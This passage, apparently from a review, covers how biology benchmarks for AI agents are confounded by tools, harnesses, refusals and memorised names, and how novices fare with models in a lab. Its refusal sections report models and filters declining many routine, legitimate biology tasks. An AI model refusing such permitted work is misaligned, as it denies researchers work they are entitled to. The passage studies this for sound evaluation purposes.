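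GPT-5.2 Pro's scores with files were artificially low because the interface Laurent and colleagues used didn't accept the right file types. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that it is bad at reading sequence files.

Scores on LABBench2 were 26 to 46 points lower than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the family, because the new benchmark is harder, not because of tool use. Laurent and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options, wrote many new questions, chose longer protocols and often made the model find its own sources. Further tests would be needed to tell how much each change contributed to the drop.

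### Supplying a dedicated tool

VirBench tests a narrower skill than LABBench2. An agent has to retrieve every viral sequence in NCBI Virus, a public database, that meets certain conditions, such as host and collection date. The benchmark has 120 of these queries, and people checked the correct number of sequences for each one by hand. In *Paving the way for agents in biology*, Luebbert (2026) reports how six agents performed with and without gget virus, a program her team built to handle the retrieval.

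Without gget virus, the agents' mean accuracies ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%, and their answers varied between runs. For one query with 266 matching sequences, Claude Sonnet 4 returned 106 in one run, 15 in the next and 5 in a third. With gget virus, every agent scored above 90%, with GPT-5.5 reaching 99.7%, and the answers varied much less between runs.

The agents didn't learn any virology from the program, so most of the original gap between them must have come from the difficulty of operating the database. Luebbert says the agents often understood a query well enough to attempt it but had no reliable way to run it. The NCBI Virus website applies some filters that no single programming interface offers, and the agents made more mistakes when a query combined more than three or four conditions.

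Luebbert also says the choice of model matters much less once agents have the program. That is true for someone who needs a roughly complete dataset. But she puts the required accuracy at effectively 100%, and an agent that scores 91% is still 30 times as far from 100% as one that scores 99.7%.

All six agents could in principle have found gget virus themselves, but only GPT-5.5 did, in one of its 360 runs. That run produced its only correct answer in three attempts at the query. The tool therefore made a large difference only when Luebbert's team supplied it. Luebbert expects the benefit to shrink as models get better at working with awkward databases, so the effect measured in VirBench may soon be out of date.

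A better search tool can also change scores on the original LAB-Bench questions. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) presents a tool that takes a question in ordinary language, searches a large collection of life-science papers, and returns the relevant sentences. On a version of LitQA2 without multiple-choice options, a GPT-5.4 agent scored about 8 points higher with this tool than with web search. On LAB-Bench as a whole, the tool raised average scores by up to 4.2 points. Scores on sequence tasks rose by 11.3 points, which is surprising for a tool that searches the literature. Someone comparing a GPT-5.4 agent that used this tool with one that used web search might wrongly attribute the difference to a newer model.

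### The same model in different harnesses

LatchBio tested the effect of changing only the harness by pairing 508 runs of Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, with runs in another harness, Pi. Opus 5 produced about three times as much reasoning in Claude Code, and the runs cost about four times as much. But in 87% of pairs, both runs passed or both failed. LatchBio says the other 13% split about evenly between pairs where only the Claude Code run passed and pairs where only the Pi run did.

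Thirteen percent of 508 pairs is 66. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √66 / 508, or 1.6 points. So the two harnesses probably differ by no more than about 3 points on this mix of tasks. They could differ by more on a particular kind of task, and LatchBio reports that each harness does better in some areas of biology.

Two runs in the same harness also disagree sometimes, so the 13% may overstate how much the harness matters for individual tasks. If Opus 5 had a 93% chance of passing some tasks and a 7% chance of passing the others, two runs in one harness would also agree 87% of the time. LatchBio doesn't report how often repeated runs in the same harness agree, so all of the disagreement could be chance.

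Its examples do suggest that some of the disagreement is real, with extra checking under Claude Code correcting one answer and spoiling another. One task asked how many subtypes of a certain immune cell were in a sample. Under Pi, Opus 5 grouped the cells once and answered four. Under Claude Code, it repeated the grouping in many ways, found that one group was pairs of cells stuck together, and correctly answered two. Another task asked how specific a marker gene was. Both runs calculated about 19%, which was correct, but the Claude Code run then treated the figure as distorted by contamination and submitted 85%.

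*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested harnesses and models on the same 16 tasks. In these tasks, an agent analyses microscope images from published studies, for example by counting cells or following bacteria as they move. The agent gets the raw images and a biologist's request, and a program compares the agent's results with the study's. Scores run from 0 to 1.

Pan and colleagues ran six agent harnesses three times on each task, all with GPT-5.6 Sol as the model. Average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. When they kept one harness and tried six models, the range was almost the same, from 0.51 to 0.65. On these tasks, the choice of harness affected scores about as much as the choice of model. The three harnesses designed for biology scored between 0.50 and 0.57, and the three general-purpose ones scored between 0.58 and 0.65. Some of the biology harnesses were meant to work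 with a human, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

Three models ran in both Claude Code and DeepSeek Harness, a similar program for coding agents:

| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scores higher than Opus 5 in Claude Code but lower in DeepSeek Harness. The interaction is 0.09, mostly because Sol did 0.07 worse in DeepSeek Harness than in Claude Code. But Sol's lead in Claude Code is only 0.02, too small to trust when scores vary so much between runs. In 40% of the combinations of agent and task that Pan and colleagues examined, three identical runs differed by more than 0.2. As in the invented example, the evidence that the harness affects the two models differently is stronger than the evidence that their ranking reverses.

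One task accounts for most of the difference between Kimi K2.6's average scores in Claude Code and DeepSeek Harness. On the bacteria-tracking task, it scored 0.00 in Claude Code and 0.64 in DeepSeek Harness. Averaged over 16 tasks, that gap contributes 0.04 of the 0.05 difference.

The variation between identical runs was six times the variation due to the choice of agent. When Pan and colleagues compared each agent's best run on every task, five of the six agents scored within 0.04 of each other. With the worst runs, the agents differed by 0.18. The agents could mostly reach similar results and differed mainly in how often they did, so scores from a benchmark that runs each task once partly reflect luck.

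GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek's V4-Flash didn't work in the Claude Code harness because their provider sometimes sent an empty response, which the harness treated as the end of the task. Pan and colleagues left these combinations out. If they had counted the failures as zeros, the two models would have looked incapable of analysing images, although both scored above 0.5 in DeepSeek Harness.

Pan and colleagues helped develop one of the six agents, Agentic-J, but it came fifth, so there is no sign that their involvement affected the results. They also cite BiomniBench, a benchmark of biomedical data analysis, in which changing the harness affected scores more than changing the model generation did. LatchBio's evidence suggests the opposite, at least for average accuracy. This may be because two well-made harnesses for coding agents are more alike than the six Pan and colleagues tested. In BIABench,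 Opus 5 also scored almost the same in two harnesses of that type.

Some parts of a harness matter much more than others. FlowBench tests whether models can plan, repair and interpret bioinformatics analyses, and its developers switched parts of their harness on and off. None of the plans were structurally complete when the developers removed the requirement to state how steps depend on one another, but all were complete with that requirement and a single instruction to check for missing steps. Cribbs also reports, in *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?*, that completeness fell by 23.7 points when the harness had the model try again after a failed check. Claude Opus 4.7 without special software planned as accurately as the best commercial agent tested, so that agent's score is not evidence that its harness helped.

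### Is programming part of biology?

One might object that these differences reflect general programming skill rather than biology, since a model doesn't know any less biology because its script crashed. On this view, a ranking that reverses when a task requires code shows only that the task measures something besides biology, and evaluators should remove the coding requirement and measure what is left.

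The objection is valid for some tasks. Many excellent biologists can't program, and Pan and colleagues say that the skills for analysing images with code are scarce in many biology laboratories. A version of the task without code is a better test of whether a model understands how an experiment works, because a model that understands the experiment could still fail the coding version by writing a faulty script.

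But much of current biology can't be done without code. The images in BIABench total 13.9 GB, and some are three-dimensional films too large to give a model directly, so the agent has to use programs to analyze them. The sequencing data in BixBench3 are larger still. Knowledge alone can't answer questions about data like these, such as how many cells an image contains.

*GenoMAS* (2025) used 20 public biology tasks in which an agent forms a hypothesis from a dataset, and included a baseline that answered without analysing the data. This baseline scored about 70 out of 100 on 9 tasks, because the answer could be inferred from the question, and about 1.5 on the other 11. The second score is low partly because those 11 tasks are by definition the ones the baseline failed. However, an agent that analysed the data solved several of them, so they weren't impossible. Removing the analysis to get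 a purer test of biology would leave very little to measure in those 11 tasks.

It's also hard to separate biological skill from programming skill. FlowBench tested how well 23 models plan analyses from two kinds of request. Most models scored at or near 100% when the request named the programs to use, but every model scored between 44% and 57% when it gave only the biological goal and the data. Both versions require a valid workflow, so the difference comes from choosing a suitable method, which is part of what computational biologists are trained to do. The most expensive model cost nearly 800 times as much as the cheapest and did no better. But a plan passed only if it matched a set of programs the developers had approved in advance, so some of the failed plans may have been reasonable.

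On BIABench, by contrast, average scores rose by 0.01 or less when Pan and colleagues gave two models a detailed expert protocol with recommended methods and hints about settings. Scores on individual tasks changed much more. V4-Flash went from 0.32 to 0.94 on tracking bacteria and from 0.83 to 0.42 on counting cells. The results may differ from FlowBench's because FlowBench grades the plan and BIABench grades the result. An agent can choose the right method and still apply it badly or fail to notice that the output is wrong.

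Workman, of LatchBio, argued in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) that a model can know biology and write code and still be unable to extract scientific insight from real data. LatchBio has a commercial interest in this claim, but the cholesterol problem in GeneBench illustrates his point. The code for that problem was short, and the difficulty lay in seeing which corrections the data needed. Li and Ho wrote GeneBench because they thought existing benchmarks mostly tested recall, routine pipelines or single steps of an analysis.

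Luebbert offers another reason why programming skill might not carry over. Software projects have standard interfaces and tests that quickly show whether a change works, while biological data are scattered across databases with their own formats and unwritten conventions. An agent that is excellent at fixing software can still retrieve the wrong sequences because it doesn't know which records count as complete genomes, a piece of biological knowledge it needs only when handling the data.

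If the tool-use effect comes from general programming ability, models with higher scores on software benchmarks should lose less when a biology task requires code, in every area of biology. If it comes from knowing how biological data work, software scores should predict the loss poorly, and the same model might lose a lot in genetics and very little in microscopy. DISSECT's two pairs are too few to tell which explanation is right. Under either one, a ranking reversal would call for a second score, but the explanation affects what evaluators should call that score and whether they could take it from an ordinary coding benchmark instead of writing new biology tasks.

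## Refusing a task and being unable to do it

A low score on the coding version of a task doesn't always mean that the agent wrote bad code, because it may never have tried. Developers train models to decline requests that could help someone cause harm, and many biology tasks resemble such requests. An agent can leave a task unsolved in three ways:

- Model refusal: the model considers the request and declines it.
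- Filter refusal: separate software that the provider runs blocks the request or the answer.
- Inability: the model tries and fails.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes its filters as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks for protected biology work or when the model produces a harmful output. When a filter blocks a request before the model sees it, the tester doesn't learn whether the model would have refused or whether it could have done the task.

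### What a multiple-choice score can hide

A program that grades multiple-choice answers typically marks a question wrong if the response contains no answer letter. Suppose one model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, while another refuses 40 and gets the other 60 right. Both score 60%, although the second model made no mistakes on the questions it answered. *Same Biology, Different Scores* criticises standard multiple-choice benchmarks for failing to separate these cases. A model that refuses every question scores zero, which is lower than the roughly 25% that a model with no biology knowledge would get by guessing among four options.

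Refusals can greatly lower a model's benchmark score. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with strict biology filters, and Vals AI scored it on GPQA Diamond in two ways, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. When an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions that Fable 5 refused, the score was 93.18%, the second highest on the list. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, which put Fable 5 in 94th place. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 37% of the questions.

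Some answers fall between refusal and full help. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 questions about protein design, in sets of three that differed mainly in how risky the protein was. The rate of flat refusal ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. On the riskiest questions, half of the 18 leading models often hedged and gave partial help, which a yes-or-no measure of refusal does not capture. A grader who expected a complete answer could mistake this caution for limited knowledge.

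### BioSecBench-Refusal

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals by agents. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 red-team tasks, which are invented scenarios with a hidden hazard. The study ran each of 16 combinations of model and harness three times on every task.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. The routine tasks contain many words, such as "pathogen", that might trigger a filter, so these rates don't show how often models refuse ordinary biology. Not every refusal of a routine task is a mistake, since many of the tasks have some potential for misuse and developers can reasonably disagree about which ones to refuse.

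Most refusals came from provider filters. On routine tasks, the filter blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's attempts, and the model itself declined another 4%, or about 7% of the requests that reached it. When Wintermute and colleagues instead asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether each task was acceptable, the filter still blocked 40%, but the model rejected another 20%, or a third of the requests that reached it.

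Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more red-team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues infer that the wording of the request triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone doesn't show this, because it would also appear if some providers blocked more of everything, whatever their filters respond to. The 16 combinations also come from only four providers, and half use Anthropic models.

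### Refusals in ABC-Bench

Refusal rates can also vary between tasks in the same benchmark. Liu and colleagues counted an attempt in ABC-Bench as refused if the provider returned a refusal, or if the agent cited safety concerns and submitted no answer or only a partial one.

| Model | Fragment design | Liquid handling | Dual-use task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 0% | 90% |
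| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The published scores exclude refused attempts. On that basis, Claude Opus 4.6 is the best model on fragment design, with a perfect score of 1.00 on the 42% of attempts it didn't refuse. If refusals counted as zero, it would score 0.42, below Kimi K2.5's 0.74.

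Liu and colleagues say that every model they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks. But three of the models refused every attempt at the dual-use task, so their results on it are evidence about their safeguards, not their ability, and can't show whether they would beat the median expert.

### Refusals that depend on the tools

Refusals like the ones in DISSECT that disappeared without a tool interface can distort any comparison of matched pairs. Suppose a model solves 90% of tasks without code. With code, it refuses half of them and solves 90% of the rest. Its score halves to 45% if refusals count as failures, even though it is just as good at the tasks it attempts.

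The harness can also change how often the same model refuses. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that, on a spatial biology benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in the Pi harness but 16.8% in Claude Code. Claude Opus 5 refused more in Claude Code than in Pi on all of LatchBio's benchmarks outside biosecurity.

Agents may be especially prone to refusals partly because each step gives a filter another chance to act. If each step had an independent 2% chance of triggering a block, an agent would fail to finish a 30-step task 45% of the time. Outside biosecurity, LatchBio found that most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after it had started the analysis, typically after four commands. A benchmark with longer tasks could therefore produce more refusals even if its subject were no more sensitive.

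### Three scoring rules

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts. It refuses 40 and gets 45 of the other 60 right. An evaluator can score this in three ways:

- Count refusals as failures: 45/100 = 0.45.
- Exclude refusals: 45/60 = 0.75.
- Report bounds: between 45/100 = 0.45 and (45 + 40)/100 = 0.85.

The lower bound is the score if the model would have failed every refused task, and the upper bound is the score if it would have solved them all, so the distance between them is always the refusal rate. An evaluator still has to add the sampling uncertainty from having only 100 attempts.

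Suppose a second model refuses nothing and gets 60 right. It scores higher than the first model if refusals count as failures (0.60 versus 0.45), but lower if the evaluator excludes them (0.60 versus 0.75). The first model's bounds don't determine which model is better, because 0.60 lies between 0.45 and 0.85.

The treatment of refusals changed which agent led *BioSecBench-Function*. The benchmark, by Wang, Xu and colleagues, gave agents 111 tasks on working out biological function from experimental data. With refusals excluded, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code led with 50.3%. With refusals counted as failures, it fell to 42.3%, and Grok 4.6 in xAI's own harness led with 44.1%. Opus 5 refused 17% of its attempts and Grok 4.6 only 0.6%. Depending on how many of the refused attempts would have succeeded, Opus 5 would have scored between about 42% and 59% without refusals, and Grok 4.6 between about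 44% and 45%.

Neither lead is large for a benchmark of 111 tasks, and the choice of rule changed some scores by much more. Counting refusals as failures lowered scores by 0 to 14 points and moved Claude Opus 4.8 in the Pi harness from third place to eleventh.

### Why excluding refusals can bias a score

Excluding refusals treats the answered tasks as a fair sample of them all. Let r be the share of tasks the model refuses, p its success rate on the tasks it answers, and q the success rate it would have had on the refused ones. Its success rate on the whole benchmark would be (1 − r)p + rq, so exclusion overstates this by

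p − [(1 − r)p + rq] = r(p − q)

In the example, the model refuses 40% of the tasks (r = 0.4) and solves 75% of the rest (p = 0.75). If the refused tasks are harder and the model would have solved only 25% of them, its true success rate is 0.55, and excluding refusals overstates it by 0.20. If they are easier and it would have solved 95%, the true rate is 0.83, and excluding refusals understates it by 0.08. The bias disappears only if the model refuses nothing or would solve the same share of the refused tasks as of the others.

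There is good reason to doubt that the two groups are alike. LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks on pathogens but never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish. Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks on a pharmacology benchmark, too few for a useful comparison with Opus 5.

*BioSecBench-Function* shows how misleading excluding refusals can be, even for a single model. In one category of 13 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 100% in Pi and 58% in Claude Code. Wang and colleagues explain that the model refused tasks in Pi that it attempted and failed in Claude Code. When refusals were counted as failures, the scores were 38% and 36%.

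An evaluator can reduce the problem by comparing models only on tasks that all of them answered, but the result then doesn't measure their ability on the other tasks. Item response theory offers another correction. If other models have answered the refused tasks, the evaluator can use their answers to estimate how hard those tasks are, and allow for this when estimating the refusing model's ability. However, the one-dimensional version assumes that a model's results on zebrafish tasks predict how it would do on pathogen tasks of known difficulty, so an evaluator can't rely on it when testing whether biology capability has one dimension.

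### How refusals can look like a second ability

Different refusal rates can also make one ability look like two. In this invented example, each model would solve the same share of tasks in both subjects if it attempted them all. Only model A refuses any tasks, and its refusals count as failures.

| Model | Share it could solve | Pathogen tasks it refuses | Score on plant biology | Score on pathogens |
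|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 70% | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 0% | 60% | 60% |

A ranks first on plant biology and last on pathogens, so from the scores alone it would appear to be bad at pathogen biology. With more models and benchmarks, factor analysis could find a second factor that separates pathogen benchmarks from the rest. That factor would reflect real differences between models, but in their safeguards rather than their knowledge of biology.

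ABC-Bench shows how much the scoring of refusals can affect the correlation between two tasks. Across the eight models, scores on fragment design and liquid handling correlate at about −0.15 when refusals are excluded and about −0.55 when they are counted as failures. With so few models, neither correlation is reliably different from zero. But counting refusals as failures makes the two tasks look more like opposing skills, mainly because three Claude models that did well on liquid handling refused the fragment design task in at least half of their attempts.

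Excluding refusals may not remove the false dimension, because the bias r(p − q) differs between models and subjects. A second factor that separates models by provider is especially suspect, because refusal rates also differ by provider. In *BioSecBench-Function*, OpenAI models refused 31.4% of attempts and Anthropic models 24.6%, compared with 3.9% for Google and 0.7% for xAI. An analyst can check whether models' scores on the second factor correlate with their refusal rates, and whether the factor still appears when the analysis includes only tasks that every model attempted.

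### What a model can do and what users can obtain

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that evaluators should report how much of a model's capability reaches its users. A laboratory that wants to analyse viral sequences gains nothing from a capable model that refuses the job. A refusal therefore counts as a failure when measuring what users receive, unless the product passes the request to another model. In that case, it is fairest to score the answer the user finally gets.

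Wang and colleagues prefer to keep refusals out of a measure of ability. They argue that a model can demonstrate capability only on tasks it attempts, and that counting refusals as failures penalises safeguards, even though refusing is sometimes correct. Ability also matters when governments and developers assess danger, because someone who gets around the safeguards can use it. A score that counted every refusal as a failure would make a dangerous model look harmless.

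A refusal is not evidence of inability, as Wang and colleagues rightly argue, or of ability, so their argument supports reporting bounds on scores more than it supports excluding refusals. They acknowledge that refusals confound their scores in a way they can't correct. Testing the model without its filters would be better, but outsiders often can't do this, and the model may still refuse some tasks even without them.

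What users can obtain from a model also changes faster than the model's ability. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. In August 2026, it announced a retrained filter that diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in Anthropic's own tests. Scores that counted those diversions as failures could have risen sharply without any improvement in Fable 5 itself. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' refusal scores change from day to day, and takes this as evidence that providers keep adjusting their safeguards. Access also depends on the user, since Anthropic gives verified life scientists more permissive safeguards for some models. A score for what users can obtain therefore needs a date, a description of the user's access, and the names of the model and the harness.

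## Whether a single biology score measures what it claims to

Suppose a model refuses no questions on a biology benchmark and gets 80% of them right, and its developer announces that it "scores 80% on biology". Even if the percentage is exact, the announcement may mislead, because the model was tested on a particular set of questions rather than on biology as a whole. The degree to which a score measures what people say it measures is called construct validity, a concept psychologists have used since the 1950s. Kearns explains that it matters for AI because users and policymakers care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

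### Four parts of construct validity

A biology benchmark should cover its subject, but its score also depends on how many questions test each skill. Suppose 80 of its 100 questions test recall and 20 test data analysis, and a model gets 72 of the recall questions and 8 of the data-analysis questions right. The model scores 80%, but with the same accuracy on each kind of question, it would score 65% if the benchmark had equal numbers of both. Biology has no official proportions, so neither mix is the correct one. Benchmarks also leave out some of the work biologists do. Many use images that scientists selected for their papers, and OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that these may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory results. It introduces BioBasicsBench, released in November 2026, which has 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data. Interpreting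 data is still only part of laboratory work, which also includes handling samples.

A biology score should agree with other measures of biology. If models that do well on one biology test do badly on another, at least one of the tests measures something narrower than biology. In one small example, GPT-5.5 led on practical virology but trailed older models on rare knowledge. Agreement can also be misleading, since two multiple-choice tests might rank models similarly only because both reward ruling out wrong options.

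A biology score should measure something that tests of other subjects don't. If biology tests correlate with mathematics tests as strongly as they do with each other, then a score of 80% on biology shows general ability rather than ability specific to biology. The general factor makes this a real concern, since Epoch AI found that benchmarks in the same category correlate only a little more than benchmarks in different categories.

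Finally, the score should predict how useful a model is to people doing biology. A model that scores 80% should help them more than one that scores 60%, and only results from their work can show whether it does.

### Hiding the names

Many biology benchmarks give an agent evidence about a named gene, drug or disease and compare its conclusion with the recorded outcome. Their developers want to measure reasoning from evidence, but an agent that recognises the name may already know the outcome. This is a problem of separation, because the score mixes reasoning with memory. Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, changed the names and the evidence independently to find out which of them the scores depend on. They mostly tested Claude Opus 5, with these versions of the prompt:

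| Condition | Change to the prompt | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| As written | None | What is the ordinary score? |
| Blind | Replace names with meaningless codes and keep the evidence | Does the score depend on the names? |
| Delete | Remove the evidence and keep the names | Can the agent answer without the evidence? |
| Placebo | Swap in the evidence from another case | Does any block of data have the same effect? |
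| Recall | Remove the evidence and the question, and ask for the recorded result | Does the agent already know the answer? |
| Positive control | Add an invented line that is right 95% of the time | Can the method detect an agent using evidence? |

They applied the blind condition to four published sets of tasks, two of them from LAB-Bench.

| Task | Questions | What the prompt supplies | Accuracy with names | Accuracy without names |
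|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence questions | 21 | The sequences | 0.952 | 1.000 |
| Database questions | 35 | A name to look up | 0.629 | 0.171 |
| Finding genes from screening experiments | 50 | A description of the research | 0.660 | 0.120 |
| Gene identification | 147 | A name and a list of candidates | 0.742 | 0.082 |

The gene-identification task is to pick the gene responsible for a trait. Hiding the names removed all of the model's advantage over guessing, which would score 0.093. On the sequence task, the model got 20 of the 21 questions right with names and all 21 without them. That is too few questions to show that names make no difference there, but the result makes sense because the prompt still contains the sequence needed for the answer.

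Without the gene names, nothing in the prompt connects a candidate to a known result, so even an expert geneticist would have to guess. The collapse on gene identification therefore shows that the task contains almost no evidence to reason from, not that the model failed. Knowing which genes affect which traits is part of biology, so 0.742 could be a fair measure of knowledge of genetics, but it would be a poor measure of reasoning from genetic data. A benchmark's validity therefore depends on what its score is said to measure, and "80% on biology" could mean either knowledge or reasoning.

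Brilli and Georgila varied the amount of evidence for 96 questions from LitQA2, which asks about individual research papers. They supplied the key passage from each paper and removed its words in stages without removing any names. At each stage, they compared accuracy with and without the names. The last column of the table is a calculation explained below.

| Words removed | With names | Without names | Gap | Gap expected from a constant penalty |
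|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| 33% | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| 66% | 0.865 | 0.771 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| 100% | 0.531 | 0.396 | 0.135 | 0.148 |

Hiding the names lowered scores more when less evidence was available, and chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.004). Brilli and Georgila take this to mean that names matter little when the evidence is sufficient. They point out that at 66% neither score is near the maximum, so saturation alone doesn't explain the pattern.

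However, saturation may explain more of it than they allow, because the same penalty lowers the score by fewer points near the top of the scale. If hiding the names always lowered the log-odds of success by 0.6, however much of the passage remained, the gaps would be those in the last column, all of which are within the study's margins of error. Names may therefore help equally at every stage, but the help is hard to see when the model already gets 99% right. Either way, the names matter little when interpreting a LitQA2 score from a test that supplies the passage.

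### Why deleting the evidence proves little

A more obvious test is to remove the evidence and see whether the score falls. Brilli and Georgila did this with their own benchmark of 286 gene-disease pairs, each with a drug programme that had completed a Phase II trial, the middle stage of clinical testing. The agent received a dossier of genetic data and had to predict whether the programme went further. About 52% of the programmes did.

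The model's accuracy was 0.783 with the full prompt. With the names hidden, it fell to 0.531, barely better than always giving the more common answer. With the names but no dossier, it was 0.836.

Deleting the dossier can't establish that the model ignores evidence or is confused by it, because deletion also shortens the prompt, changes its format and removes the invitation to use the data. The placebo, a dossier from another case, was meant to separate these effects, and it lowered accuracy in much the same way. However, the real dossiers contained very little information. A simple statistical model trained on 17 of their genetic measurements scored 0.495 on these pairs, which is worse than always giving the more common answer. An agent that studied such a dossier carefully would do no better than one that skipped it, so deletion and placebo tests can distinguish the two only when the evidence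 is known to be informative.

The positive control checks whether the method can detect evidence. When the added line agreed with the correct answer 95% of the time, accuracy rose to 0.962. When the line was unrelated to the answer, accuracy fell to 0.479 because the model followed it almost every time. The method can therefore detect a model that follows a direct hint, but this control doesn't test whether it can detect one that combines a dozen weak clues.

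The recall condition gives better evidence about where the answers came from. Brilli and Georgila asked for the recorded result and allowed the model to say that it didn't know. It answered for 238 pairs and was correct on 83.6% of them. Its earlier predictions for the same pairs, made without a dossier, were correct on 84.9% and matched its answers in the recall condition on 93.7%. The model also estimated how many drug programmes the database listed for each pair, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the true numbers. Nobody could work out those numbers from biology, so the model must have learned something about the records. It is less certain that the model used this knowledge to make its predictions, since it was not reliably more accurate on the pairs it said it recognised.

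A model given a code in place of a gene's name can't use what it has learned about the gene's function, so the 25-point drop on the clinical task is an upper limit on the effect of recognising the pair. Brilli and Georgila tried replacing the name with a description of what the gene does, but the model identified the exact gene from 114 of 120 descriptions, compared with 2 of 72 cases when it was given codes. There may be no way to hide a well-known gene's identity from a model and still let it reason about the gene's biology.

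The model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. With names hidden, it was right 53% of the time and its average confidence was 64%. When the prompt supplied a false identity, its accuracy fell to 20% but its confidence rose to 71%.

All of these results come from two Claude models in one harness. Hiding the names lowered the smaller model's gene identification score by 62.6 points and Opus 5's by 66.0, but the two models may share training data because they come from the same developer. The sample is also too narrow to show whether the findings count against treating biology capability as a single dimension. If hiding names lowers every model's score by about the same amount, the rankings stay the same and the scores only need a more accurate label. If some developers' models lose much more than others, memory of published results is a separate dimension.

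### Novices at a computer and novices in a laboratory

Researchers can check whether scores predict anything outside the test by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Two studies from February 2026 measured uplift among people with little experience of biology. Both gave participants models from mid-2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

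In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each did longer coding tasks under just one of these conditions.

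Novices with models scored higher than those without on seven of the eight benchmarks. The average score was 27.7% with models and 5.1% without on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 77.8% and 16.7% on fragment design in ABC-Bench. On the eighth benchmark, everyone received the key research paper, and novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without.

With models, novices' overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. Zhang and colleagues summarise this result by saying that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

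Even on computer-based tasks, a model's score poorly predicted how well people did with its help. On LAB-Bench, models working alone scored 60.5%, while novices who used them scored 42.2%. Many novices checked the models' answers, which may have led them to reject correct ones.

The laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised controlled trial of 153 people, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. Everyone had internet access, and about half, chosen at random, could also use language models without the developers' safety filters. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how to do it.

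The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). There were some signs of a benefit. More people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although that gap could be chance, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

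So few people finished that the main comparison could reliably detect only very large effects. If AI models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model to all five tasks in the trial, including two simpler ones. They estimated that people were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task with AI models, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is consistent with anything from a moderate handicap to a large benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one.

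Uplift was probably smaller in the laboratory than on the computer-based tasks, as the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also suggests, but the two studies don't quite rule out that it was the same. On a rough calculation, if models had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.16, as they did for the computer-based tasks, about 17 of the 77 people would have finished, not 4. That would be 3.4 times the success rate without models, which is above the trial's interval for this ratio (0.24 to 2.62). But the odds ratio in the computer study is uncertain and could be as low as 2.63. In that case, about 12 people would have finished, which is 2.4 times the rate without models and just inside the interval.

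Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted the trial's result poorly. According to Hong and colleagues, they expected success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. Many experts evidently overestimated how much high benchmark scores would carry over to the laboratory.

### Is practical ability a separate dimension?

Hong and colleagues let participants use whichever models they liked and switch between them, and didn't compare the models with one another. The contrast therefore can't prove that models have a "paper" ability and a much weaker "practical" one. If ability in biology is a single dimension, the model with the best benchmark scores should also have been the most useful in the laboratory, but nobody knows whether it would have been.

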